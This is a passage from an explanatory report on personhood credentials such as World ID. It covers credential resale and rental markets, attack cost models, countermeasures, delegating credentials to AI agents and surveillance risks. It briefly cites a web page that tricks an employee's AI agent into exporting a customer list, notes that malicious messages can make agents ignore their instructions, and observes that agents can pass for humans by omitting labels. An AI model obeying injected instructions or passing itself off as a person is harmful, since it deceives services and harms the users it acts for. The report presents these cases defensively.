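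These benefits don't depend on whom a user knows, unlike those of a PGP signature. Everyone on a Zoom call can see Alice's badge, even if they have never used World. Employers can also make enrolling easier by putting an Orb in the office. Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the firms bringing the system into their workplaces, though Torpey notes that Bain's crypto arm had already invested in World's coin. No bank had signed up as a named customer.

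Other services still have little reason to require an Orb scan. Only about 18 million people have had one, roughly 0.2% of the world's population, so a website that required it would turn away nearly everyone. If the website makes the scan optional, people who skip it lose little. World has made the first benefit easier to get than PGP did, but outside the workplace most people can still ignore it.

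## What stops people from selling, renting or losing their credentials?

An issuer can check a person perfectly and give them exactly one credential, and that person can still sell it. Better scanners and document checks can't prevent the sale, because nothing went wrong at enrollment.

### Why a buyer's proof looks like the owner's

If Joe copies his secret to Mallory's phone, her phone produces equally valid proofs and the same nullifiers. A bank clerk might notice that Mallory doesn't look like the photo on Joe's ID, but a service that accepts personhood credentials never sees a photo. *LinkDID* (2023) calls anonymity and non-transferability "fundamentally in conflict" for this reason. Its scheme makes holders prove they know the private key behind a credential. That stops a thief who copied the credential without the key, but Joe can give Mallory both.

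Joe can lend his credential without giving away his secret. *zk-X509* points out that a certificate holder can keep the key and sign whatever someone else needs to register. With a personhood credential, Mallory could start opening an account, forward the service's request to Joe, and have Joe's phone make the proof. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and then hand them over to AI, much as bots already send CAPTCHAs to workers who solve them for a fraction of a cent. No cryptography can stop a willing holder from lending a credential, according to *zk-X509*, and preventing it without giving up privacy is still an open problem.

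Holders can also lose control of a credential against their will, and a remedy that works in one case may do harm in another:

| What happens | Example | Will the holder report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Joe gives Mallory his secret for cash. | Probably not, unless he gains by taking it back. |
| Rental | Joe opens one account for Mallory and keeps his credential. | No, because he did it for the money. |
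| Coercion | An employer keeps a worker's phone and uses her credential. | She may want to but not dare. |
| Theft | Malware copies Alice's secret. | Yes, once she notices. |
| Deception | A recruiter offers Alice a gift for an eye scan and keeps the credential. | She may not know she has one. |

Theft can also happen before enrollment. Biometric Update reported in January 2026 that criminals could buy a scan of someone's ID with a matching selfie for about the price of a takeout meal. An issuer that enrolls people online with a document and a selfie might give Mallory a credential in Alice's name. Alice might find out only when she applied and the issuer rejected her as a duplicate.

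### When does renting a credential pay?

Mallory makes money on an account if

v > p + c

where v is what the account earns before the service closes it, p is the price of a real person's cooperation, and c covers other costs, such as running the AI. Requiring a credential raises p, but fraud that earns enough will still pay.

Suppose Mallory wants 10,000 accounts on a service that allows one per credential. If people rent out their credentials for $20 each, she would pay $200,000. Most services today ask only for a phone number that can receive a text message. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of passing that check in the year to July 2025. Sellers also offer ready-made accounts, and DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) lists one website's asking prices for accounts on X in August 2026.

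| What Mallory buys | Price each | Price of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message check, UK | $0.10 | $1,000 |
| Text-message check, US | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| Text-message check, Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |
| New X account | $9 | $90,000 |
| Old X account | $20 | $200,000 |
| Rented credential (assumed price) | $20 | $200,000 |

A $20 credential costs 77 times as much as an American text-message verification, but no more than an old X account. Buyers pay extra for old accounts because services trust them more.

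Text-message checks cost somewhat more to pass than they appear to, because attempts often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If Mallory had to pay for failed attempts too, the 21% rate would raise the American price to about $1.24 per working account.

A credential, on the other hand, may cost less per account than it appears to. Nullifiers limit Mallory to one account per credential at each service, but the same 10,000 credentials can open 10,000 accounts at each of ten services, for $2 an account. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, analyze defenses that require a resource for each identity when several identities can share one. If a resource costs p and supports m identities, then g identities cost

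p × (g/m, rounded up) + g × c

instead of g × (p + c). A service that allowed three accounts per credential would let Mallory open 10,000 accounts with 3,334 credentials, for $66,680. For phone numbers, Maleki and colleagues found that estimates made per account overstated an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

One recommendation is to cap how many identities can share a resource. A nullifier enforces such a cap, but only within one service. A cap across all services would require the services to recognize the same holder, which the credential is meant to prevent.

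### Which abuses a higher price deters

Raising the price of a credential to $20 would make a lot of spam unprofitable. According to a 2022 study that the University of Cambridge cites, about ten euros buys 200 fake comments, or roughly five cents each. A spammer would have to sell 400 comments to earn back $20. On a forum that allowed five posts a day, that would take 80 days, and a spammer banned sooner would lose money. Fake followers and repeated free trials earn similarly little per account.

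A $20 fee to rent a credential will hardly deter a scammer who expects to take $2,000 from one victim. The credential still limits how many accounts the scammer can run at once without finding more people to rent from.

Political manipulation may also be worth the higher price. Researchers found a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. That many accounts would cost $114 at X's average price of ten cents per verification, and $22,800 with rented credentials, which a government could easily afford. Political buyers already seem to use the market for fake accounts. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, though researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram.

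Swinging a close local vote could cost even less. If the town's poll about its main street is heading for a margin of 100 votes, a shopkeeper could reverse the result by spending $2,020 to rent 101 credentials from residents who weren't going to vote. A secret ballot wouldn't prevent this, because the shopkeeper could cast the votes personally.

The supply of sellers limits such attacks. Only residents have the town's credential, so Mallory couldn't rent 10,000 in a town of 6,000 people at any price. Recruiting even a few hundred residents would mean approaching many strangers, any of whom might tell the town.

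### The markets for World IDs

People were already trading World IDs in May 2023, before World (then called Worldcoin) had launched its coin. Buyers in China, where the company didn't operate, paid as little as $30 for the credentials of people in Cambodia, Kenya and a few other countries. Gizmodo relayed a Chinese report that the buyers were getting iris data, but the company said they were buying World IDs. The Block's *Sam Altman's Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reported that the company acknowledged the trade and announced countermeasures. According to the company's statement in Cryptonewz (2023), someone had offered people incentives to sign up, and their World IDs then went to another person's app.

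A similar trade appeared in Singapore in July 2024. People queued in a shopping mall basement to have their eyes scanned, and many were migrant workers who seemed to be following agents' instructions. One worker said the agents paid each of them about $45 in cash for their new accounts and coins (The Star's *Seven under Singapore police probe for allegedly buying and selling Worldcoin accounts* (2024)). If that was in Singapore dollars, it was about US$34.

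On 7 August 2024, Singapore police announced that they had arrested four men and a woman and seized more than 200 phones (Singapore Police Force's *Four Men And One Woman Arrested* (2024)). Three of the men had allegedly recruited people and taken over their accounts. The suspected offense was providing payment services without a license, which carries a fine of up to S$125,000, up to three years in prison, or both. By September, seven people were under investigation. DL News reported that the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, had warned the public against trading their World IDs.

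The trade may have continued. In April 2026 the pseudonymous cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT claimed that people were selling verified accounts cheaply on Telegram (Islam, in *ZachXBT Accuses Worldcoin of Biometric Data Abuse as WLD Falls*). He gave no price, so his claim is weaker evidence than the arrests in Singapore.

An assumed price of $20 is not necessarily too low, even though the earlier prices were $30 and US$34. The Singapore agents also got the coins, and the buyers in 2023 could expect some when the coin launched, so the proof of personhood alone might have cost less. Since then, the coin has lost most of its value, but the credential has gained other uses. If a concert ticket reserved for verified people resells for $100 more than it cost, a scalper has a good reason to pay $20 for a credential.

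Accounts that have passed a state's identity check are also for sale. In August 2026, DomainTools found a Chinese wholesaler asking 23.30 yuan, about $3.20, for TikTok accounts. Its range included accounts advertised as having passed real-name verification. These are asking prices on websites run by fraudsters, and the most expensive accounts may cost more, but a government ID check doesn't guarantee a high price.

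### Tying the credential to a phone

An issuer can lock Joe's secret inside his phone's security chip, much as the European wallet ties its credentials to a key in such a chip. Malware then can't copy the secret, and Joe can't sell it without handing over the phone. If a secondhand phone costs $50, the price of Mallory's 10,000 accounts rises from $200,000 to $700,000.

Device binding is much less effective against rental, because Joe can keep the phone and approve Mallory's requests as they arrive. It also excludes people without a suitable phone and causes trouble for families who share one. Holders can't back up the secret in case they lose the phone. Device binding does little for someone under coercion, because an abusive partner or employer can take the phone.

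### Repeated face checks

World introduced a face check in September 2024 to combat the sale and theft of World IDs. Users take a selfie, which the software compares with the image from their Orb scan (Haig, *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*). According to Biometric Update, a version of World ID announced in April 2026 also lets a service confirm that the same verified person is present throughout a session.

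The phone compares the selfie with earlier images, so the service doesn't receive the selfie. But the phone has to keep those earlier images, which World used to delete by default, according to Worldcoin's *Understanding Personal Custody and its benefits* (2024). The check may also reject people whose faces have changed since enrollment, and it is awkward for people who cover their faces.

Each service decides whether to require the check. WorldDAO describes this as a choice between more assurance and less friction. A service that wants quick sign-ups may choose less assurance, and a stolen or purchased World ID will keep working there.

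Even a strict face check can't stop Joe from taking a selfie whenever Mallory pays him to, but it forces Mallory to keep paying. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) examines a system in which each identity must complete a new human task in every time window. If one person can complete at most τ tasks in a window, m people can maintain at most m × τ identities, so the human work required grows in proportion to the number of identities. A face check is stricter, because Joe's face works only for Joe's credential. If 10,000 holders each charged $1 for a weekly selfie, Mallory would pay $520,000 a year on top of the original $200,000.

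This calculation assumes that software can't pass the check. But criminals already fool live video checks with tools that imitate a camera, as Biometric Update reported. Someone who bought Joe's credential could also buy enough photographs and video of him to try this.

Face checks may make coercion worse. An employer who needs to scan a worker's face every week has a reason to keep her nearby, and can hold the phone up to her face whether or not she agrees.

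### Expiry

If credentials expire quickly, Mallory also has to keep paying the holders, because they have to return to the issuer for new ones. If credentials lasted three months and holders charged $20 each time, 10,000 credentials would cost Mallory $800,000 a year. Accounts that Mallory had already opened would keep working unless services also asked for a new proof from time to time.

Adler and colleagues suggest that some issuers may find short expiry periods easier than repeated checks of the holder's identity, which are hard to do privately. But honest holders would have to renew just as often as everyone else. If credentials expired every three months, someone who struggled to reach the county office the first time would have to return every three months.

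In-person renewal does have an advantage over online renewal for people under coercion. Whoever controls the victim has to let her visit the office, where a clerk can speak to her alone.

### Penalties for the seller

If Mallory misuses an account that Joe verified, the service can ban Joe's nullifier. Joe then can't join that service himself, but he may never have wanted to. He would lose much more if all services shared their bans, but to do that they would have to match his nullifiers, and he would lose his privacy everywhere.

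A service can also look for signs that an account has changed hands. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) gives the example of an account with six years of quiet posts about a hobby and then six weeks of coordinated political messages. The study didn't test a detector for such changes. DomainTools advises services to watch for a login from a new region and device, followed immediately by a change to the recovery email address. A service that checks for these signs has to keep detailed records of its users' behavior, and it may wrongly suspect someone who has just moved abroad and bought a new phone. It would also miss Mallory if she rented Joe's credential to open a new account, because there would be no earlier behavior to compare.

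Legal penalties could deter sellers more than the loss of one account would. The Singapore police warned that people who gave away or sold their accounts would be liable for any crimes committed using those accounts. But a nullifier doesn't reveal who a seller is, so police would have to catch the seller some other way. In Singapore, they began investigating after receiving reports about the trade.

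Both bans and legal liability can punish victims. If someone forces Alice to verify an account and then uses it for fraud, the service will ban her nullifier. To appeal, she might have to give up her anonymity and explain what happened. A victim who expects the police to treat her as an accomplice may say nothing.

### Deposits

A service could demand a deposit with each credential and keep the money if it finds abuse. Joe would want Mallory to cover that risk. If the deposit is D and the chance of losing it is q, an account now costs Mallory

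p + q × D + c

With a $50 deposit and a 50% chance of losing it, the rented credential would cost $45 instead of $20.

Honest holders eventually get their money back, but they need to have it to begin with. At the median Indonesian wage in the Idena study, $50 was about 70 hours' pay. Maleki and colleagues warn that raising the price of a resource can be regressive when attackers can spread the cost over several identities and honest participants can't. Paying by card may also reveal the holder's name to the service.

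Idena's locked stake was also meant to discourage sales, but it couldn't do so when participants never had the private key.

### Taking a credential back

An issuer can let the original holder cancel a credential and get a new one. Since December 2023, people have been able to reset a World ID by visiting an Orb (Biometric Update). This helps victims of theft and makes buying a credential riskier. If half of all sellers took their credentials back within days, Mallory would have to buy two, at $20 each, for each one that lasted, on average.

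Because Joe could reclaim his credential after selling it, Mallory would offer less for it, but Joe might also accept less. Reclaiming would then reduce permanent sales but leave short rentals possible, and a short rental is all Mallory needs if services check the credential only once, at registration.

Replacing a sold credential raises the same problem as replacing one on a lost phone, because the new secret lets the holder open a second account at every service. The holder can also sell the new credential. An issuer could allow each person one reset a year, but someone who had two phones stolen in that year would have to wait for the second reset.

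Reclaiming gives people under coercion a way out even if they can't get their phone back. A worker whose employer controls her credential could go to an Orb alone and cancel it. The employer would notice when the old credential stopped working and might guess what she had done. The issuer could delay the cancellation for a few weeks, or until a time she chose. That would give her a chance to get away, but the employer would control the credential until then.

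## What does a credential prove when an AI agent acts for its holder?

People who never sell or lose their credentials may still let software use them. Suppose Alice asks an AI agent on her phone to follow the gardening forum and answer questions about roses. When the forum requires proof that a person holds the account, the agent uses the phone to generate it while Alice is asleep. The proof is valid and contains her nullifier.

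The proof shows that a person once passed the issuer's checks and that a person or program can now use that person's secret. It doesn't show that a person is typing. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) treats each human whom World ID has verified as a single channel of influence, but only to the extent that nobody can resell the credential, share it or have an automated agent generate it. Alice's phone could demand her fingerprint before every proof, so that she would have to be present each time, but she still wouldn't have to read what the agent posted afterward.

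If a service can't establish that a person is present, it may be enough to know whether a person is accountable for what the agent does and how many other agents that person is running.

### Lending a login or granting permission

The easiest way to put an agent to work is to give it your own login, but then every record of what it does names you. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of a web page that tricks an employee's agent into exporting a customer list at two in the morning. The company's logs show a legitimate export by that employee. Such arrangements appear to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities and 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

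Delegation keeps the identities of the person and the agent separate. In Estonia, an accountant files a company's taxes under her own identity, using rights that the company has granted her. Ilves (2026) points out in *Built for Delegation* that the tax office can therefore see that she isn't the owner, what she may do and when her authority ends. When an AI agent does the same work with the owner's login, the tax office sees only the owner. Under a technical standard from January 2020, a single token (data that a program presents to gain access) can name both the person who delegated and the party acting for them. Darinor says most agent software doesn't use this standard.

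### How a holder delegates to an agent

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, adapt two standards that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a calendar app read Alice's flight bookings without knowing her airline password. OpenID Connect adds a provider that confirms who she is. With agents, the process would go like this:

1. Alice signs in to the provider, which gives her a signed token about herself.
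2. She registers her agent with the provider, or the company that makes the agent does so for her. The agent gets its own token, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. Alice signs a third token, the grant. It contains hashes of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the forum.
5. The forum checks the signatures, makes sure that the grant is still in force and covers the request, and charges the use to Alice's limit.

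Alice's grant for the forum might contain:

| Part of the grant | Alice's entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | The identifier of her gardening agent |
| Allowed | Read all threads and post up to two replies a day |
| Forbidden | Send private messages or change account settings |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |
| Cancellation | An address where the forum can check whether she has withdrawn the grant |

South and colleagues argue that instructions in ordinary language, such as telling the agent to be sensible, are too ambiguous to rely on, and a malicious message can make an agent ignore them. They suggest that Alice write what she wants in plain words, have an AI model turn it into precise rules, and approve the result. Conventional software then enforces the rules. If somebody tricks the agent into trying to send private messages, the forum blocks the attempt because the grant forbids it.

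Rules work better for resources, such as folders and accounts, than for open-ended tasks. For example, it is hard to write a rule that defines which replies about roses are helpful. The software can request Alice's approval for anything the rules don't cover, but people who get too many requests approve them without looking, much as guests at keysigning parties stopped reading passports.

An agent may also start subagents and pass part of the job to them. Each step should narrow the permission, so Alice's agent could let a subagent post one reply a day but not three. If the forum can check every step, nobody can pass on more permission than they received, so the forum doesn't have to trust everyone in the chain the way a PGP user had to. Otsuka and colleagues report that OAuth handles one step well but that no standard for checking longer chains was in use by April 2026.

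This scheme, as described, identifies the account at the provider that authorized the agent. If Alice can open ten accounts with the provider, she can get ten limits. South and colleagues suggest adding a personhood credential, though they don't work out the details. Alice's phone could make a proof that includes her nullifier for the forum and a hash of the grant, so that the proof works only for that agent. The proof would show that one person had authorized the agent, without revealing her name. *Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes something close to this for Europe, with credentials from national governments. A person vouches for a program, and a website admits it within that person's quota. The quota is needed because one person could otherwise vouch for any number of programs.

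### How 1,000 agents get one vote

Suppose Alice runs 1,000 agents, each with its own key and a valid grant to vote in the town's poll about the main street. Every grant comes with a proof from the same credential, so every agent presents the same nullifier, 81c4. The town counts the first agent's vote and refuses the other 999, without needing to know how many agents she has.

Quotas work the same way. If the forum allows each person five posts a day, Alice's 1,000 agents share those five posts. If it allowed each agent five, she could post 5,000 times a day.

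However, the forum's quota can fail when requests arrive at the same time. Suppose Alice has used four of her five posts, and her 1,000 agents each submit another at once. If the forum checks every request before recording any of them, it accepts all 1,000. An applicant can exploit the same mistake by starting two enrollments at once. The remedy is to reserve a place in the quota before acting on a request, as *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes for limits on what an agent may do or spend.

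Exa, a search service for AI agents, already applies a per-person limit using AgentKit, World's software for linking agents to World ID. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, each verified human gets 100 free searches a month, however many agents they run. Alice registers her agent's cryptocurrency wallet in a public list called AgentBook. When the agent requests a search, Exa sends it a challenge, which the agent signs with the wallet's key. Exa checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook to find an anonymous code for the person behind it, and checks how many free searches that person has left. Alice's 1,000 agents would share her 100 free searches each month and could pay for more.

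AgentKit is also meant for agents that shop or make reservations, as Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* explains. A shop with 500 hats to sell could limit each verified human to one, no matter how many agents that person runs.

Agents that deal with one another need such limits too. Before buying from a stranger, an agent might ask other agents whether the seller is honest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who creates all the agents that recommend the seller. This is the vouching attack that Douceur described in 2002. The proposed defense is to tie each agent to a verified person and disregard endorsements when many come from the same person. Agents would therefore need to know which endorsements share a source. A nullifier for the reputation system could show them this without revealing what the person does elsewhere.

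A per-person limit doesn't stop Mallory from paying 1,000 people to authorize her agents. It also provides only limited accountability. If Alice's agent posts spam, the forum can ban her nullifier, which shuts out her and all her other agents. But if the agent books a hotel room and cancels too late, the hotel can't tell from the nullifier whom to bill. It will probably want a name or a payment card, which a forum can manage without.

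### Identifying the agent instead

Other proposals identify the agent but not who is behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier and recording attributes such as how it behaves or which other systems it works with. A service could use these to decide which tasks to trust the instance with. But Otsuka and colleagues warn that a credential showing what an agent is can't guarantee what it will do, since the same model can respond differently to the same input. Thousands of copies of the same agent can also run at once, so a service can't tell from the agent's name how many there are.

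Signed web requests serve a simpler purpose, identifying whose software is visiting a website. Websites have long relied on the name a bot gives itself, such as GPTBot, but any program can use that name. Under IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft standard, the bot signs its requests and says where to find its public key. Its operator publishes the key in a directory at a standard web address, and the website uses it to check the signature. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), lets operators also publish an agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, already checks such signatures and, according to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, recommends that they expire after about a minute.

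Registries list agents so that others can find them and check their records. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews several for blockchains, including ERC-8004, which has separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and checks of their work. But registering agents doesn't by itself limit how many one operator can create. PGP's keyservers had a similar weakness, since anyone could upload as many keys as they liked.

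All these methods can show that an honest agent is an agent, but none can show that an unlabeled visitor is human, because an agent that wants to pass for a person can leave out the label. Suppose the forum gets 600 visits from people, 300 from agents that sign their requests and 100 from agents that don't. If it turns away every signed visit, 100 of the remaining 700 visits, or one in seven, still come from agents. The ban also gives honest operators a reason to stop signing. If half the signed visits lost their signatures, the forum would admit 850 visits, 29% of them from agents.

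Agents therefore need an incentive to label themselves, such as a free quota or faster access. A personhood credential avoids this problem because visitors who claim to have a person behind them must prove it. A visitor without a credential might still be human, but the forum doesn't have to guess whether they are.

Estonia plans to combine labels with delegation. In June 2026 its prime minister announced official digital identities for AI agents. Ilves, giving a personal view of a public discussion, describes a more modest plan than the legal rights for bots that many newspapers reported. Each person could request a second identity code from a separate series, perhaps starting with 9, and use it for all their agents. The code would link every agent to its owner, so the state could hold owners accountable and apply a limit per person, but owners wouldn't have the anonymity of a personhood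 credential. The plan also can't help if somebody gives an agent their own card and PIN.

### What World and Zoom have released

World launched AgentKit in March 2026. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, remarked that a company built to protect people from bots was now helping bots borrow a person's humanity. In October it added a set of tools for banks that also includes agent verification, as Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reported. Its products make different claims:

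| Feature | What it attests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AgentKit | Somebody who passed an Orb check registered this agent's wallet | Whether that person knows what the agent is doing |
| Proof of Human | Somebody passed an Orb check and counts as one unique person | Who or what is using the phone |
| Proof of Presence | Somebody passed a quick check on a phone | Whether that person has other accounts |
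| Zoom badge | The person on the video matched a selfie and an Orb image at the last check | Who is on the video now, and whose words they are speaking |

Browserbase, which rents out web browsers for AI agents, reserves some of them for agents registered through AgentKit. It promises in its documentation that a real human is behind each of these agents. But the Orb check happens only once, so this may mean only that someone registered the wallet months ago.

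AgentKit may also give up some of the privacy that World ID offers. World ID's nullifiers differ from service to service so that nobody can match them. Exa describes AgentBook as a shared list that links each wallet to a code for its owner. This seems to imply that every service gets the same code for Alice, in which case services could match all her agents. They could do that anyway if she used the same wallet everywhere. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, explains why such matching could reveal more than ordinary web tracking. An airline's website can record that someone looked at flights, while her agent's instructions might include that she has a medical condition, has a limited budget, and needs to reach a job interview without her employer finding out.

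The Zoom badge comes closest to showing presence, since it requires a live face. But because the badge lasts 24 hours by default, someone else could join a call from Alice's account at 4 p.m. with the badge she earned at 9 a.m. To reduce this risk, a host can make everyone pass the check in a waiting room before joining, or request a new check during the call (Zoom, 2026). A finance director who gets an urgent request to transfer money during a call should request a new check even if the caller already has a badge. Even a new check wouldn't show whether the person on the video was reading out an AI's answers.

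Payment companies have concentrated on authority instead of personhood. Google's protocol for agent payments has the user sign a mandate tied to the contents of a particular purchase, while Visa's lets merchants check which agent they are dealing with. A shop that only wants to be paid may not need anything more. If it sells scarce concert tickets, it also needs a limit per person, which neither check provides by itself.

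### The case for letting agents in

Some people need an agent to use the web at all, such as those Flanagan mentions whose disabilities make websites hard to navigate. Others may prefer to use one. South and colleagues worry that spaces meant only for people will shut out these useful agents, sometimes by accident. Australia's age limit for social media, for example, can require a face scan or a government ID, which an agent doesn't have. South and colleagues would let a platform admit agents linked to verified users for particular purposes, such as looking up a friend's details to help write an email.

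World makes a commercial argument for the same policy. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), World cited Amazon's decision to block an agent called Muse soon after its launch, and argued that such blocking frustrates users and can cost websites money. World thinks websites should limit use and purchases per person, because the number of people is finite while the number of agents can keep growing. World sells the tools for enforcing such limits, so it has an interest in the argument. Websites that block agents have interests too, since, as Flanagan notes, an agent can compare prices and buy something without its user seeing an advertisement.

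For many services, a per-person limit is enough. An airline doesn't care whether Alice or her agent chooses the seat, as long as someone pays and she can't reserve every seat. Requiring a human to make the booking would hurt her without protecting anyone.

### When only a person will do

Other services exist so that people can hear from one another, and limiting each person to one agent solves little for them. A survey is meant to collect respondents' own opinions, and people on a dating site want to know whom they are talking to. If everyone sent one agent to answer a survey, there would be no Sybil attack, but the survey would measure the agents' opinions.

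Limits designed for people may also be too generous for agents. If the forum has 10,000 members who each post about once a week, it gets about 1,400 posts a day, and few members come near the limit of five posts a day. If every member had an agent that used the whole allowance, the forum would get 50,000 posts a day without anyone breaking a rule. Lowering the limit to one post a day would still allow 10,000, and it would interrupt the few people having a real conversation.

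Such services need evidence that the person is present at the time. A face check at the moment of voting is better evidence than a credential from last year, provided that software can't fool it. Meeting in person is better still. Neither shows who wrote a text, though. A watermark, a hidden pattern that some AI systems add to their output, can show that a text came from an AI. But a text without one might have come from an AI that doesn't add watermarks, and signed requests have the same limitation.

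To establish who wrote something, somebody has to watch them write it, as in a supervised exam. The town could ask residents to write their comments in the town hall without their phones. Residents could still memorize a chatbot's text, but that takes more effort than pasting it. Few online services could ask this much of their users, so most will probably have to accept that they don't know who wrote a comment.

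A service can also let an agent do part of a task and require the holder to do the rest. Alice's agent could find the town's poll, read the documents aloud to her and fill in her address. The town could require a face check only when she chooses an answer. That would help residents who rely on an agent to use a website, but the town would still need a clerk to help those who can't manage the face check.

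## Can credentials work without giving issuers or governments a means of surveillance?

If Alice joins a forum using a credential from her county office, a zero-knowledge proof can hide her name from the forum and her forum account from the county, but it can't stop the county from keeping a list of everyone who enrolled or from refusing to enroll her. The risk of surveillance therefore also depends on who holds the other records and what the law lets them do.

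### Where power and data still gather

| Where | What cryptography can prevent | What depends on law or promises |
|---|---|---|
| Enrollment records | The issuer connecting Alice's name to her accounts | What the issuer records, how long it keeps it and who may see it |
| Biometric databases | One organization reading scans that several hold in pieces | Those organizations not combining their pieces |
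| Cancellation lists | Services learning which credential Alice has | Who goes on the list, and why |
| Phone makers | A proof revealing which phone made it | Which phones and software the maker approves |
| Network data | Nothing, unless Alice also hides her internet address | How long services and network operators keep their logs |
| Refusal to enroll or renew | One office refusing alone, if others can issue without it | Appeals, courts and the rules on who qualifies |

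An enrollment list can be sensitive even though it doesn't show anyone's accounts. Being on the list reveals little if nearly everyone in the county has a credential. But if only 40 people have one, and most of them wanted it for a forum that criticizes the sheriff, anyone on the list is probably a member of that forum. The list still reveals less than PGP's keyservers did, because they published who had vouched for whom.

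A careless way of canceling credentials can undo the privacy of the proofs. Hoepman (2024) pointed out in *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?* that some issuers put a web address in each credential. Services visit that address to check that the credential is still valid, which lets the issuer see every use.

Phone makers gain power when issuers tie credentials to a phone's security chip. Moro notes in *So Many Anonymous Credentials, So Little Adoption* that wallets depend on hardware interfaces that phone makers control. If an issuer accepts only phones that Apple or Google certifies as secure, those companies help decide who can have a credential. Someone who has replaced their phone's operating system to avoid Google may not qualify.

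Network data can link accounts that the cryptography keeps separate. Suppose Alice votes in the town's poll at 8:15 and posts on the forum at 8:17, both from her home connection. If the town and the forum compare their logs, they can guess that the nullifiers 81c4 and e07b belong to the same household. She can hide her address with a relay such as Tor, but many websites block such relays.

An issuer can refuse to renew Alice's credential without surveillance, even if it can't tell which credential is hers. Credentials that expire after three months would help against sales and rentals, but they would also give a hostile government four chances a year to shut her out.

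### One issuer or many?

Having several issuers, as Adler and colleagues recommend, weakens the limit on accounts. If k issuers don't compare their applicants, one person can get k credentials and use them all at a service that accepts every issuer.

| Issuers (k) | Most accounts per person at a service that accepts all of them | People an attacker needs for 10,000 accounts | Pairs of issuers that would have to compare applicants |
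|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 1,225 |

The shopkeeper who is 100 votes behind in the town's poll needs 101 more to take the lead. With one issuer, that takes 101 more people. With five issuers, 26 supporters who have already voted once can add 104 votes by using their other four credentials. With 50 issuers, three supporters can add 147 votes the same way. Few people would qualify with all 50, but anyone determined to cheat will collect more credentials than an ordinary voter, who has no reason to get a second.

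However, if there is only one issuer and it refuses Alice, she has no other to try. If there are five, she can try the other four, unless the same government controls them all.

If the issuers do compare applicants, they need a common way to recognize people. A county that checks tax numbers and a company that scans irises can't compare their lists, so every issuer would have to collect the same evidence. That removes much of the choice that having several issuers was supposed to provide. Comparing applicants also creates a shared index of people, which is what opponents of a single issuer wanted to avoid.

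### Comparing applicants without sharing a list

Private matching lets two issuers find duplicates without showing each other their lists. Suppose the county and a charity both enroll people by tax number. Hashes wouldn't hide the numbers, which are as easy to guess as passport numbers. Instead, each issuer picks a secret exponent, a for the county and b for the charity. Both convert Alice's tax number into the same starting number, h, and then:

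1. The county computes h^a and sends it to the charity, which raises it to the power b.
2. The charity computes h^b and sends it to the county, which raises it to the power a.

Both results equal h^(a × b), so if Alice is on both lists, the same code appears twice. For example, let h = 4, a = 3 and b = 5, and keep only remainders after division by 23. The county computes 4³ = 64 and sends the remainder, 18. The charity then computes 18⁵, which leaves 3. In the other direction, the charity computes 4⁵ = 1,024 and sends the remainder, 12. The county then computes 12³, which also leaves 3. With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither side can work backward from what it receives.

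The match itself reveals to the county that Alice also went to the charity. That information is dangerous if the charity serves people who have fled violent partners. The county could also run every resident's tax number through the procedure and reconstruct most of the charity's list, so the charity has to limit how many numbers it will compare.

With 50 issuers, it is simpler to keep one index of codes and split the secret exponent among, say, five organizations. An issuer needs help from any three of them to turn a tax number into a code, and then checks whether the code is already in the index. No issuer learns where Alice enrolled before, and someone who steals the index can't test guesses at tax numbers without help from three of the organizations. Two scans of the same eye never match exactly, so iris codes need a more complicated calculation, like the one in World's system of splitting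 iris codes.

If any t of n organizations can do the calculation together, then any t of them can also misuse it, and any n − t + 1 can block it by refusing to take part. If three of five are needed, three could spy together and three could block enrollment. If all five are needed, spying would take all five, but any one of them could stop everybody from enrolling.

A shared index also makes mistakes harder to escape. If it wrongly lists Alice as enrolled, all 50 issuers will refuse her.

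Threshold issuance divides the power to grant credentials in a similar way. In the earlier blind-signature example, the issuer received 7 from Alice and used its private number, also 7, to return 28. Three offices could instead hold that private number in parts, as 1, 2 and 4. They would compute 7¹, 7² and 7⁴, which leave remainders of 7, 16 and 25 after division by 33. The product of these remainders is 2,800, which leaves 28 after division by 33, the same number the single issuer returned. A corrupt clerk in one office then can't create credentials for invented people. More elaborate versions need only three offices out of five, so one hostile office can't keep Alice out either. But the offices still have to agree on whether she has enrolled before, and if they are all in one country, its government can give orders to all of them.

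Services can also decide how many accounts per person to tolerate. A forum that accepts five issuers may have a few members with five accounts each, but Mallory would still need 2,000 people to get 10,000 accounts. The town could accept only one issuer for its poll. That issuer would have a lot of power over who votes, but the town already depends on a single electoral roll in its elections.

### The EU's digital identity wallet

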